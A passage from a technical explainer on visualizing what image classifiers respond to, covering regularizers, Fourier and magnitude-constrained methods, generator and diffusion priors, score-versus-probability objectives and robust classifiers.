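| L2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Weighted by squared frequency | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.09 |

The weighted penalty nearly eliminates the fine wave but also lowers the score by almost 90%. That is worthwhile if the fine wave is meaningless grain, but if it is the texture of fur, the penalty has removed something the classifier uses to recognize animals.

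### What the penalty does achieve

In a real network, the L2 penalty's main effect is on extreme pixel values. According to Yosinski and colleagues, it tends to stop a few of them from dominating the image. Such isolated values are rare in photographs and don't help a viewer.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also aimed to keep pixel values within a bounded range, but they changed the formula. They penalized the sixth power of each pixel's strength, so doubling the strength multiplies the penalty by 64, instead of 4 as with L2, and moderate values add very little to it. They also capped every pixel at twice a typical strength. The cap alone was not enough, because without the penalty many pixels ended up at the limit.

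In the setting that Yosinski and colleagues judged best overall, the decay rate was only 0.0001, which would shrink an image by about 1% over 100 steps. Most of the regularization came from blurring. Later work still uses the L2 penalty in this minor role. *SALVE* (2025), for example, combines it with a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels and with random transformations of the image.

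### Penalizing fine detail

Total variation is a penalty on the differences between neighboring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi add it up over the image as

Σ ((difference to the right)² + (difference below)²)^(β/2)

With the standard exponent, β = 1, the penalty depends on how much the brightness changes in total and not on how abruptly. A single jump of 10 levels adds as much to the penalty as ten steps of 1. This produced isolated spikes in the images. With β = 2, the jump adds 100 and the ten steps still add 10, so the spikes disappear but the image gets blurrier.

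The version with β = 2 is almost exactly the weighted penalty from the example. On a row of 224 pixels, a ten-cycle wave has about 99 times the penalty of a one-cycle wave of the same strength. Mahendran and Vedaldi used this version, together with small random shifts, to make class images of a tree frog, a black swan, a goose and a cheeseburger on three classifiers. Parts of the objects, and sometimes whole objects, were easy to identify, but their arrangement was still scrambled.

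Blurring the image during the ascent has much the same effect. At each step, the L2 penalty weakens every wave by the same factor, while a blur weakens fine waves more than coarse ones. On an image 227 pixels wide, a Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel keeps 99.96% of a one-cycle wave and 96% of a ten-cycle wave, but less than 2% of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. *Feature Visualization* therefore describes blurring as an L2 penalty scaled by frequency. It also notes that both methods suppress real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves edges, reduces this problem slightly.

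Even a smooth image of moderate strength usually has some pattern in every corner, because the gradient is rarely exactly zero anywhere. To leave the background blank, Yosinski and colleagues set some pixels to zero, choosing either the faintest ones or those that contributed least to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying its values by their gradients and adding up the three colors, since blanking out each pixel in turn would have been too slow. The four combinations they kept from their random search were:

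| Decay per step | Blur width, every 4 steps | Faintest pixels set to zero | Least important pixels set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | none | 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | 90% |

For "gorilla", the four settings gave different styles of picture. Some had mostly fine detail, some had mostly coarse shapes, and some had only sparse outlines. The network and the class score were the same each time, so the differences come from the regularizers. Yosinski and colleagues chose the settings by looking at the results, which favors pictures that match what people expect.

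### Random shifts and rotations

Another approach is to shift the image slightly at random before each step, so that the ascent maximizes the average score over many shifts. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced this method in 2015, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it gave larger and crisper structures.

The linear case shows why this removes grain. Averaging the score over shifts is the same as replacing the class's template with the average of its shifted copies. With shifts of 0 to 7 pixels, a pattern that repeats every two pixels cancels out, while one that repeats every 80 pixels keeps about 98% of its strength. As in the DeepDream test, shifting also keeps checkerboards in the gradient from building up in one place.

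At each of 2,560 steps, *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Using such transformations requires only a mild assumption, since a photographed bell pepper is still a bell pepper when it moves a few pixels. But a classifier's score may depend on exact pixel positions, and an image made this way does not reveal that weakness.

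### Ascent in a Fourier basis

*Feature Visualization* also changed what the ascent adjusts, from pixel values to the strengths of the image's waves, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. It treats colors similarly, using correlations measured in the training photographs. This technique, called preconditioning, makes the ascent change coarse waves faster than fine ones.

In the earlier example, the score is S = a + 3b. If the ten-cycle wave is typically a tenth as strong in photographs as the one-cycle wave, the program adjusts u and v, where a = u and b = 0.1v. The gradient is 1 for u and 0.3 for v, so a step of size η changes a by η and b by only 0.03η. If the program adjusted a and b directly, the same step would change b by 3η.

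The best image is still the same. With the L2 penalty on a and b, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the ratio b/a is about 0.15 after 50 steps but close to 3 after 5,000, so the picture is smooth early on and the grain returns if the ascent continues. In a nonlinear network, the new path can also lead to a different local optimum.

Olah and his coauthors couldn't tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the ascent or also acts as a regularizer. Their runs kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests the runs had stopped well short of an optimum. Preconditioning still seemed to reduce the grain with all other regularizers switched off. In the two-wave example, both observations would hold for a run that stops early.

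An L2 penalty on u and v would change the objective as well as the path of the ascent, since u² + v² equals a² + 100b². *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) runs the ascent in a preconditioned Fourier space with a small L2 penalty on the coefficients.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

Preconditioning worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used a vision transformer to make ten such images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG, and adding more random transformations did not solve it.

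Their method, MACO, separates each wave's strength from its phase, which is its position along its own direction. MACO fixes each strength at its average across ImageNet photographs, so the ascent can change only the phases. The ascent can shift the waves until they line up into edges and shapes, but it can't make a fine wave any stronger. Fixing the strengths also fixes the image's norm, so MACO is like the 2009 constraint applied to each frequency separately, and it has no λ to tune. It needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

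Fel and colleagues tested whether six other classifiers would recognize the class images of a ResNet. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 82% to 97% on images made with MACO and from 20% to 64% on images made with the earlier Fourier method. Removing cropping and noise from MACO raised the class score on another transformer from about 5 to 11.7, but moved the images further from real photographs of the class.

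Natural wave strengths don't guarantee a natural or even an effective image. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to visualize the six units that contributed most to a classifier's answer for a photograph. A ResNet-50 gave the resulting image the same class as the photograph in 92% of cases, but a vision transformer did so in only 11%. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when they visualized features from a sparse autoencoder instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the activations so that only a few features are active at once. The choice of what to maximize can therefore matter as much as the prior.

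### Generators learned from photographs

Instead of writing a prior by hand, one can learn it from photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. Two members of the group, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, had earlier trained it to reconstruct photographs from their activations in a layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. The ascent changes the code y and leaves the generator G and the classifier fixed:

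y* = arg max S_c(G(y)) − λ||y||

The penalty now applied to the norm of the code instead of the pixels, and a small weight, λ = 0.005, worked best. The group also kept each number in the code within the range typical for codes of real photographs. The images looked almost real and often showed a single, coherent object. Quality fell when they used the same generator to visualize GoogLeNet and a ResNet, whose structures differ more from CaffeNet's.

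Later methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. *Diffexplainer* (2024) adjusts the numerical representation of the prompt so that the resulting image activates the chosen class. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a text prompt for the same purpose, using the unmodified image generator Stable Diffusion. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) adjusts both the starting noise and the representation of the prompt. Its denoising procedure adds no further randomness, so these inputs fully determine the image, and backpropagation can carry the classifier's gradient back to them.

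In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) replace the class score with a comparison to real photographs. They run a random selection of photographs of the class through the classifier, record how strongly each channel responds across each photograph, and look for an image that produces similar distributions of responses. An image full of fox ears matches poorly because it produces too many strong responses in the ear channels. Small penalties on total variation and the L2 norm remove the remaining noise.

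In their comparison, a ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of its VITAL images to the intended class, against 29% of its MACO images and 21% of those from the earlier Fourier method. CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images, recognized 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 7% of the Fourier images, compared with 69% of real photographs. The low figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with the 82% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported, though the two groups used different ResNets and test classifiers.

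VITAL's pictures are impressive, but they can include features that don't raise the class score. For "tench", matching the activity in real photographs would tend to reproduce the fingers holding the fish, whether or not they raise the score. Görgün and colleagues recognize this problem for units in the middle of a network and reduce it by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the unit. Their standard method for class images doesn't use this weighting.

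### Activation against naturalness

Zhou and colleagues describe the choice of method as a trade-off between activating the feature and staying close to natural images. Let p(x) be the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) the activation of interest. Of all the distributions that reach a given average activation, the one closest to p has the form

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

The number β rises with the activation required. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A made-up example with three kinds of image illustrates the trade-off:

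| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without the object | 99% | 0 | 40% | under 0.001% |
| Photograph of the object | 1% | 5 | 60% | 0.1% |
| Grain that excites the feature | one in a trillion | 20 | 0.02% | 99.9% |

Most samples are photographs of the object at β = 1, but at β = 2 most are grain, because its activation is high enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

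Zhou and colleagues also object to looking for a single best image, because the peak of a distribution can be untypical of it. The peak of the L2 prior, for example, is the plain average photograph, but its random draws look like static. They therefore draw samples from q, using a diffusion model for p and adding the gradient of s at each denoising step. They compared methods at similar activations on 100 features of a recent vision network. Their samples averaged 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO's images and 0.33 for Diffexplainer's. The comparison used internal features, not class scores, and Zhou and colleagues expect text-guided methods to do better on classes, which are easier to put into words. The quality measure also scores natural-looking images higher, and a diffusion model is designed to produce such images.

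### What came from the classifier?

The better a prior captures natural images, the harder it becomes to tell which parts of a class image come from the classifier. A small calculation shows how a prior can add content. Let x₁ be the strength of a lawn mower in the image and x₂ the strength of grass, and suppose that the class score is simply x₁, so grass has no effect on it. Now use a Gaussian prior in which both strengths have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because mowers usually stand on grass. The best image is the product of the prior's covariance matrix and the score's weights:

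x* = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] × (1, 0) = (1, 0.8)

The image shows grass at 80% of the mower's strength, although the classifier ignores grass. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.5, which treats the two strengths as independent, the best image is (1, 0), with no grass. Because the L2 penalty assumes independence, it doesn't suppress grain, and it doesn't add plausible surroundings either.

A real example comes close to this case. Nguyen and colleagues' image for "lawn mower" contained grass, and they argued that this makes it more likely that the class unit responds to grass. They may be right, but the grass could also have come from their generator, which had learned from photographs in which mowers and grass appear together.

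They tested how strongly the generator biases the images. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They cut the copied images into quarters and shuffled them for one network, swapped the color channels for another, and blurred the images for the third. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes came out cut up, wrongly colored or blurred, while those for the ordinary classes usually did not.

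For classes such as "school bus", the generated images rarely showed the whole object. Only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed a bus in a standard, complete view. When the group moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the image generated for the new class showed an entire bus.

These results are strong because they show that the generator can draw things it did not learn to draw and that differences between classifiers appear in its images. They don't rule out the generator adding grass, which would look natural and match the training photographs. The generator also can't easily draw the fine patterns that influence classifiers, so its images give no information about them.

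Fel and colleagues designed MACO without a learned generator because they consider it impossible to separate a generator's contribution from the classifier's. A simple prior makes some attributions easier. When large green areas appeared in reconstructions made from a network's activations, Mahendran and Vedaldi could argue that they came from the network, because their penalty favored smoothness equally in all three colors. But even a weak prior can hide cues the classifier relies on. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to show a misleading cue, and Zhou and colleagues make a similar concession about their own method.

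The case for strong priors is that classifiers normally process photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi considered a network's behavior on other images less interesting, and training leaves that behavior largely unspecified. Realistic images also suggest hypotheses that researchers can test on real photographs. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that a CLIP-based classifier and an ordinary ImageNet classifier would label differently. The resulting images suggested that the CLIP classifier labels stone bridges "steel arch bridge" and plain waffles "waffle iron". They then found real photographs of such bridges and waffles in a large public collection, and the CLIP classifier made the same mistakes on them.

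That check matters because their search started from the prompt "a photograph of" followed by the class name, so the first image showed what the generator produced for that prompt before either classifier had any influence. Without a check, two strong priors can give different impressions, with no way to choose between them. For "ostrich", *Diffexplainer* produced an image that emphasizes the legs and interpreted this as the classifier's focus, while the 2016 generator produced whole ostriches. Testing the classifier on photographs of ostriches with their legs hidden would show more directly whether it depends on the legs.

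## Why maximize the class score and not the probability?

Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class score S_c because the probability P_c can rise without any new evidence for class c. For example, if three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.665. If the image changes so that the other two scores each fall by 3, this probability rises to 0.976, although the first score is still 2. Raising only the first score, to 5, would have given the same 0.976, since the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Gradient ascent on P_c can therefore produce a picture of whatever lowers the other classes' scores. They also tried maximizing P_c, and the images were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation of this reasoning.

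### What the probability rewards

The gradient of the logarithm of P_c shows how much of the ascent goes into lowering the other classes:

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

The sum runs over all classes, including c. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, this gives

∇log P_1 = 0.335 ∇S_1 − 0.245 ∇S_2 − 0.090 ∇S_3

The weight on the chosen class always equals the total weight on the other classes. With 1,000 classes and nearly equal scores at the start, the chosen class has a weight of 0.999 and each other class about 0.001, so the first steps follow ∇S_c minus the average gradient of all the scores. Later, the most probable of the other classes get most of the negative weight. For a breed of terrier, these are probably other terriers, so the ascent then emphasizes the small differences between breeds.

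A toy classifier with two classes, horse and zebra, shows what this does to the picture. Let b be the strength of a horse-shaped body in the image and s the strength of stripes, with the scores

S_zebra = b + s

S_horse = b

With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.5, the class image for "zebra" is a striped body (body strength b = 1, stripe strength s = 1), and the one for "horse" is a plain body (b = 1, s = 0). The body cancels out of the probabilities, so maximizing either log probability under the same penalty gives an image with no body. Maximizing log P_zebra gives stripes of strength 0.40, and maximizing log P_horse gives stripes of strength −0.40, with light and dark reversed. These reversed stripes are not a feature of horses and raise P_horse only by lowering the zebra score.

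The score gives the more recognizable pictures here, but the body it adds plays no part in choosing between the two classes.

### Is the softmax hard to climb?

*Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing scores gave better-looking images than maximizing probabilities, but suggests a second possible reason, that the softmax may be hard to optimize through. The gradient of P_c is P_c times the gradient of log P_c, so it nearly vanishes when P_c is close to 0 or 1. The table shows the weight of ∇S_c in each objective's gradient.

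| Current P_c | Maximizing S_c | Maximizing log P_c | Maximizing P_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Maximizing log P_c instead of P_c fixes the slow start. Programmers call this the LogSumExp trick, because log P_c equals S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k), and it has sometimes helped in making adversarial examples. Olah and his coauthors found it no better than raw probabilities for visualization. This is evidence that the slow start is not the main problem, but the logarithm does not fix the weak gradient near P_c = 1.

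Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, discuss the same choice for heatmaps that mark the important parts of a photograph. They generally prefer probabilities, because a classifier's training error depends on the probabilities and not on any single score. But they make an exception for methods that have vanishing gradients, and gradient ascent on P_c is one of these.

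The L2 penalty could also have made the 2013 probability images faint. P_c can't exceed 1, so an image whose penalty is greater than 1 is always worse than the blank image. With λ = 0.01, for example, the norm of the best image is at most 10. That is a typical change of 0.026 brightness levels across 150,528 pixel values, which is too small to see. The class score has no such upper limit. If Simonyan and colleagues used the same unreported λ for both objectives, the penalty alone might explain their result.

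Maximizing the probability can work with other settings. The 2014 replication maximized P_c, and the L2 penalty made its images clearer. According to *Feature Visualization*, a strong image prior learned from photographs also solves the problem, and probabilities can then be a principled choice. Bayes' rule explains why, since an image's probability among photographs, multiplied by P_c, is proportional to its probability among photographs of class c. The failure in 2013 is therefore weak evidence that lowering the other classes' scores spoils the images.

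### Adding the same function to every score

A more serious objection applies to the score itself. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add any function g(x) of the image x to every class score without changing a single prediction. The new probability of class c is

exp(S_c + g) / Σ_k exp(S_k + g)

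The factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. If g is 50 for some photograph, the scores 2, 1 and 0 become 52, 51 and 50, and the probabilities stay the same. But the input gradient of every score changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g, so the class images change too.

Suppose that g rewards a checkerboard. Let v be a fine checkerboard pattern with norm 1, and let g(x) = 10 × (v · x). For a linear classifier with weights w_c, the class image under the L2 penalty becomes

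I* = (w_c + 10v) / (2λ)

The same checkerboard appears in every class image, from "bell pepper" to "volcano". A photograph containing 2 units of the checkerboard scores 20 points higher for every class, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. A viewer would conclude that the classifier uses checkerboards to recognize every class, although they don't affect any of its decisions.

Objectives that compare classes don't have this problem. In the difference between two scores, g cancels. In the gradient of log P_c, g contributes ∇g − Σ_k P_k ∇g, which is zero because the probabilities sum to one.

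Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a function into a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They added up the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every class score. They then made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of an output to weight the response maps of a convolutional layer. For photographs of a soccer ball and a dog, the heatmaps based on scores moved to the top left corner, while those based on probabilities stayed on the object. Gradient ascent on a score of the altered network would presumably also fill that corner with whatever activates those units. Further training wouldn't repair the network, because the added sum has no effect on the training error.

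No objective avoids both this problem and the one in the 2013 argument. An objective that is unaffected by g must stay the same when all scores rise by the same amount, so any positive weight on S_c must be balanced by negative weights on other classes. Such an objective can always be raised by lowering those classes' scores, which Simonyan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

One compromise is to subtract the average score of all classes from S_c. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) does this with the last layer's weights when explaining single predictions, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) does it with each input's contributions to the classes. With 1,000 classes, this centered score gives S_c a weight of 0.999 and each other class's score a weight of −0.001, however probable that class is. Its gradient also stays steady as P_c approaches 1, while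 the gradient of log P_c shrinks toward zero.

### Scores as an implicit model of images

If g can change the class images without changing the predictions, the class images must contain information about something besides the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that it concerns how likely the image itself is. They treat the scores as unnormalized log-densities, meaning logarithms of probabilities that still need dividing by a common total Z:

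p(x, c) = exp(S_c(x)) / Z

Bayes' rule then gives back the ordinary softmax for the probability of class c given the image. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had already proposed this reading, and describes the ability to shift all scores together as an extra degree of freedom in the logits. Shifting all of an image's scores by the same amount doesn't change the classifier's probabilities, but it does change how likely the image is under the implicit model of images. If one image has scores of 2, 1 and 0 and another has 52, 51 and 50, the classifier gives both the same probabilities, but the second image is exp(50) times as likely under the implicit model.

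If all classes are equally common, the gradient of S_c is the gradient of log p(x | c), the log-density of images of class c. A class image made without a penalty, and with pixel values kept within a limited range, is then a mode of the implicit model, meaning an image more likely than any slightly different one. The 2013 images were made with an L2 penalty, which acts as a Gaussian prior, so they are modes of the implicit model multiplied by that prior.

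The class score splits into two parts:

S_c = log P_c + log Σ_k exp(S_k)

The first part measures how probable class c is relative to the other classes, according to the classifier, and the second measures how likely the image is under the implicit model, whatever its class. Ascent on S_c raises the sum of the two, so a feature can appear in a class image because it raises either part. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that such images may be of limited use for explaining how a classifier tells classes apart.

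### Training the implicit model

Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that input gradients show recognizable structure when the implicit model resembles the real distribution of photographs. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

One version used score matching, a method for fitting the gradient of a log-density to data without computing Z. For each photograph x, with small random noise v of variance σ², it adds a penalty based on

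(2/σ²) × (S_c(x + v) − S_c(x)) + ½ ||∇S_c(x)||²

averaged over the noise. The first term is low when the photograph has a higher score than its noisy copies, and the second is low when the score is nearly flat at the photograph. Another version had only a penalty on the size of the gradient. A third, trained with "anti-score-matching", did the opposite of score matching and rewarded upward curvature of the score, up to a limit.

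They then ran gradient ascent on the class scores, starting from random images, and used a separately trained classifier to classify each resulting image.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Class images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the images looked realistic, but those from the networks with score matching or the gradient-norm penalty were smoother and less noisy. The ordinary network's implicit model assigned higher density to noisy copies of photographs than to the originals. This is consistent with the noise in unrestrained class images, since ascent toward higher density will produce noise if the model assigns high density to noise.

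The experiment shows that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how recognizable its class images will be. The network trained with anti-score-matching classified photographs more accurately than the one trained with score matching, but its class images were recognized less than a quarter as often.

The evidence for the density explanation is weaker. The gradient-norm penalty did better than score matching, even though it doesn't explicitly fit a density. This result surprised Srinivas and Fleuret. Perhaps smooth scores matter more than an accurate implicit model. The four networks also make different predictions, so they differ by more than a shared function g.

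A second test by Srinivas and Fleuret is more suggestive. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels of a photograph, replaced those pixels with the photograph's average value, and measured the ordinary network's accuracy on the result. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks than when they were chosen using its own. An input gradient can therefore be informative about photographs in general even if it explains its own network poorly.

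### What ordinary training does to the shared function

The checkerboard example proves that some network could have misleading class images, but trained networks might still avoid the problem. In slides for a talk on their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that score gradients don't need to carry relevant information "but they still do", and leave the cause as an open question. The class images of 2013 are further evidence, since they contained parts of the right objects, such as fox ears in one image and cup handles in another. A function shared by all classes can't explain these differences.

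*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) gives a stronger reply. The last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the same features, so adding a constant to one feature's weights for all classes shifts every score equally and leaves the training error unchanged. The gradient of the error therefore never changes the sum of a feature's weights over the classes. Only weight decay changes this sum, shrinking it exponentially toward zero. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

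Once these sums are zero, the average score over all classes is the same for every image, and S_c is already the centered score, apart from a constant. The centered score depends only on the predictions:

S_c − average of S_k = log P_c − average of log P_k

Two fully trained networks with identical predictions would then have identical class images. Without weight decay, the sums keep their random starting values. These are small, because the average of 1,000 independent random weights is typically about 1/32 the size of a single weight. There is therefore little reason to expect ordinary training to produce a large checkerboard function. Someone would have to build it in, as Lerma and Lucas did.

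In practice, the shared part doesn't always vanish, and it can be related to simple properties of the image. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to reconstruct photographs from their class scores, then added the same constant to all the scores. For a robust classifier, constants of up to 0.3 in either direction mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. The effect was much weaker for a standard classifier. They also changed the brightness of real photographs and measured how far the scores shifted together. The robust classifier's shift rose with brightness, while the standard classifier's rose and then fell. The training objective doesn't favor this relationship, so they attributed it to a built-in tendency of the training procedure.

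Evidence also suggests that standard classifiers' gradients are less informative than they look. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested on four image datasets the assumption that large gradients mark the features that distinguish the classes, and concluded that standard classifiers may grossly violate it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) compared input gradients with the gradient of the log-density estimated by a diffusion model. The two looked clearly different for standard classifiers, so the implicit model is at best a rough match for real photographs.

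### From a class image to a decision

A classifier chooses a class by comparing scores, but a class image shows only what raises one of them. For an ordinarily trained network, the image is evidence about the network's predictions, but some of its content may raise the scores of similar classes just as much. Whether a feature affects a decision therefore depends on the alternatives. In the toy example, the horse-shaped body helps distinguish a zebra from a volcano but not from a horse.

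To find what separates two classes, one can maximize S_a − S_b, which cancels any term the two scores share. The resulting image may contain features that count against b instead of features of a, so it must be read differently from an ordinary class image. One can also record all the class scores during an ordinary ascent. If the "zebra" and "horse" scores rise together while a body forms, the body is evidence for both.

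Researchers still usually maximize the score. Zhu and Cangelosi do so for the reason given in 2013. For heatmaps, the better choice seems to depend on the method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods related to Grad-CAM tended to work better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients over a series of images worked better with scores. For simple gradient methods, the better choice varied.

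The objection matters more when the score itself is the result. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) studies models that several participants train without pooling their data. It runs gradient ascent for a fixed number of steps and treats the final class score as a sign of how well a model has learned that class. Adding 50 to every score would raise this measure by 50 for all classes without teaching the model anything. Subtracting the average score would remove that error.

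## Why do adversarially trained classifiers give recognizable images?

Training the classifier differently can also give cleaner class images, without changing the gradient ascent. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT found that classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples produce recognizable images under plain gradient ascent, although nothing in their training rewards realistic images.

### Training on the worst small change

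Standard training lowers a classifier's error on each photograph as it is. Adversarial training lowers the error on the worst version of the photograph within a small distance:

min_θ E[ max_{||δ|| ≤ ε} L(x + δ, c; θ) ]

Here x is a photograph of class c, θ stands for the weights, δ is a change to the pixels and ε is the largest size allowed for it. The error L is −log P_c, and E is the average over the training photographs. Each round of training has two parts:

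1. Inner search: keep the weights fixed and follow the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels for a few steps, shrinking δ back to size ε whenever it gets too large.
2. Outer update: keep δ fixed and change the weights so that the error on x + δ falls.

Adversarial training searches for adversarial examples by gradient ascent on an image, so it repeatedly finds patterns that such ascent could use to change the classifier's scores and reduces their effect.

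*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy problem to show how adversarial training changes what a classifier relies on. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which indicates the right class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 in one class and −0.04 in the other. The average of the weak features identifies the class more than 99.99% of the time, so a standard classifier relies on them. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 toward the wrong class reverses that average, and accuracy drops below 0.01%. The strong feature keeps its sign under the same shift, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The paper proves that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces one that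 uses only the strong feature.

Each class image would be a scaled copy of the classifier's weights, so the standard classifier's image would be a faint pattern spread over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's would show the strong feature.

Real networks behaved similarly. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the error at ordinary images, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradient looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones. They also moved photographs along the gradient much further than in training. The result looked like a noisy copy of the photograph with a standard network, but often like an object of another class with a robust one. Later papers call such readable gradients "perceptually aligned". Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that people ignore tiny pixel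 changes, so a network trained to ignore them too should use features closer to those people use. They described the experiments as exploratory.

### Image synthesis with one classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned the observation into a way of generating images. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 3, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and seven steps in each inner search. Spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that size is about two brightness levels per pixel value. To generate an image of class c, they then solved

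x* = arg min L(x, c), subject to ||x − x₀|| ≤ 40

Minimizing L is the same as maximizing log P_c, so the method succeeded with an objective based on the probability, even though such an objective had given Simonyan and colleagues poor images. It used no penalty on rough images, no blurring and no generator. The ascent took 60 steps of size 1, and the bound of 40 allows an average change of about 26 brightness levels.

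Santurkar and colleagues shrank the training photographs of each class to a quarter of their width, fitted a normal distribution to them, and drew the starting image x₀ at random from that distribution. Such an image can have the class's typical colors in roughly their usual layout, so some of the finished picture comes from the photographs and not from the classifier. In another experiment, they started from photographs of other classes and raised the bound to 300, which lets the ascent replace almost everything in the image. The results still resembled the target class. That network distinguished only nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect", but the experiment is good evidence that the objects didn't come from the class-specific starting images.

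Santurkar and colleagues showed randomly selected results and compared them with images from BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the difference between the statistics of a network's activations on generated images and on real photographs, so lower is better.

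| Measure | Training photographs | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |
| FID, ImageNet | not reported | 7.4 | 36.0 |

The higher Inception Score on ImageNet is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that their images are essentially adversarial examples. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool others, so these images would tend to make the scoring classifier confident. Image size also matters, since BigGAN scored only 166.5 on images 128 pixels wide. BigGAN did much better on the FID, which is a better guide to realism.

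Generators have since achieved much better scores. *Score-of-Mixture Training* (2025) reports an FID of 1.48 on ImageNet for a generator that makes each image in one step, though only at 64 by 64 pixels. Researchers now also tune generators directly on distances like FID. *AdvFD* (2026) does this at 256 by 256 pixels and, because of the tuning, also reports distances computed with networks not used in it.

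In one failed case, Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only to distinguish horses from zebras, then used it to turn zebras into horses. The images were not plausible horses, apparently because the classifier had learned to associate "horse" with blue sky. Robust training had not stopped the classifier from learning this shortcut, but it was visible in the images.

### Steering image generators

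Classifier gradients remain useful in image generation as a guide for another model. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a class's log probability to each denoising step of a diffusion model:

guided direction = s(z_t) + w × ∇log P_c(z_t)

Here z_t is the partly denoised image at step t, s(z_t) is the direction the diffusion model gives, and w sets the guidance strength. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) credits this 2021 technique with improving diffusion models enough to beat generators like BigGAN on FID, but notes that guidance also makes the images less varied.

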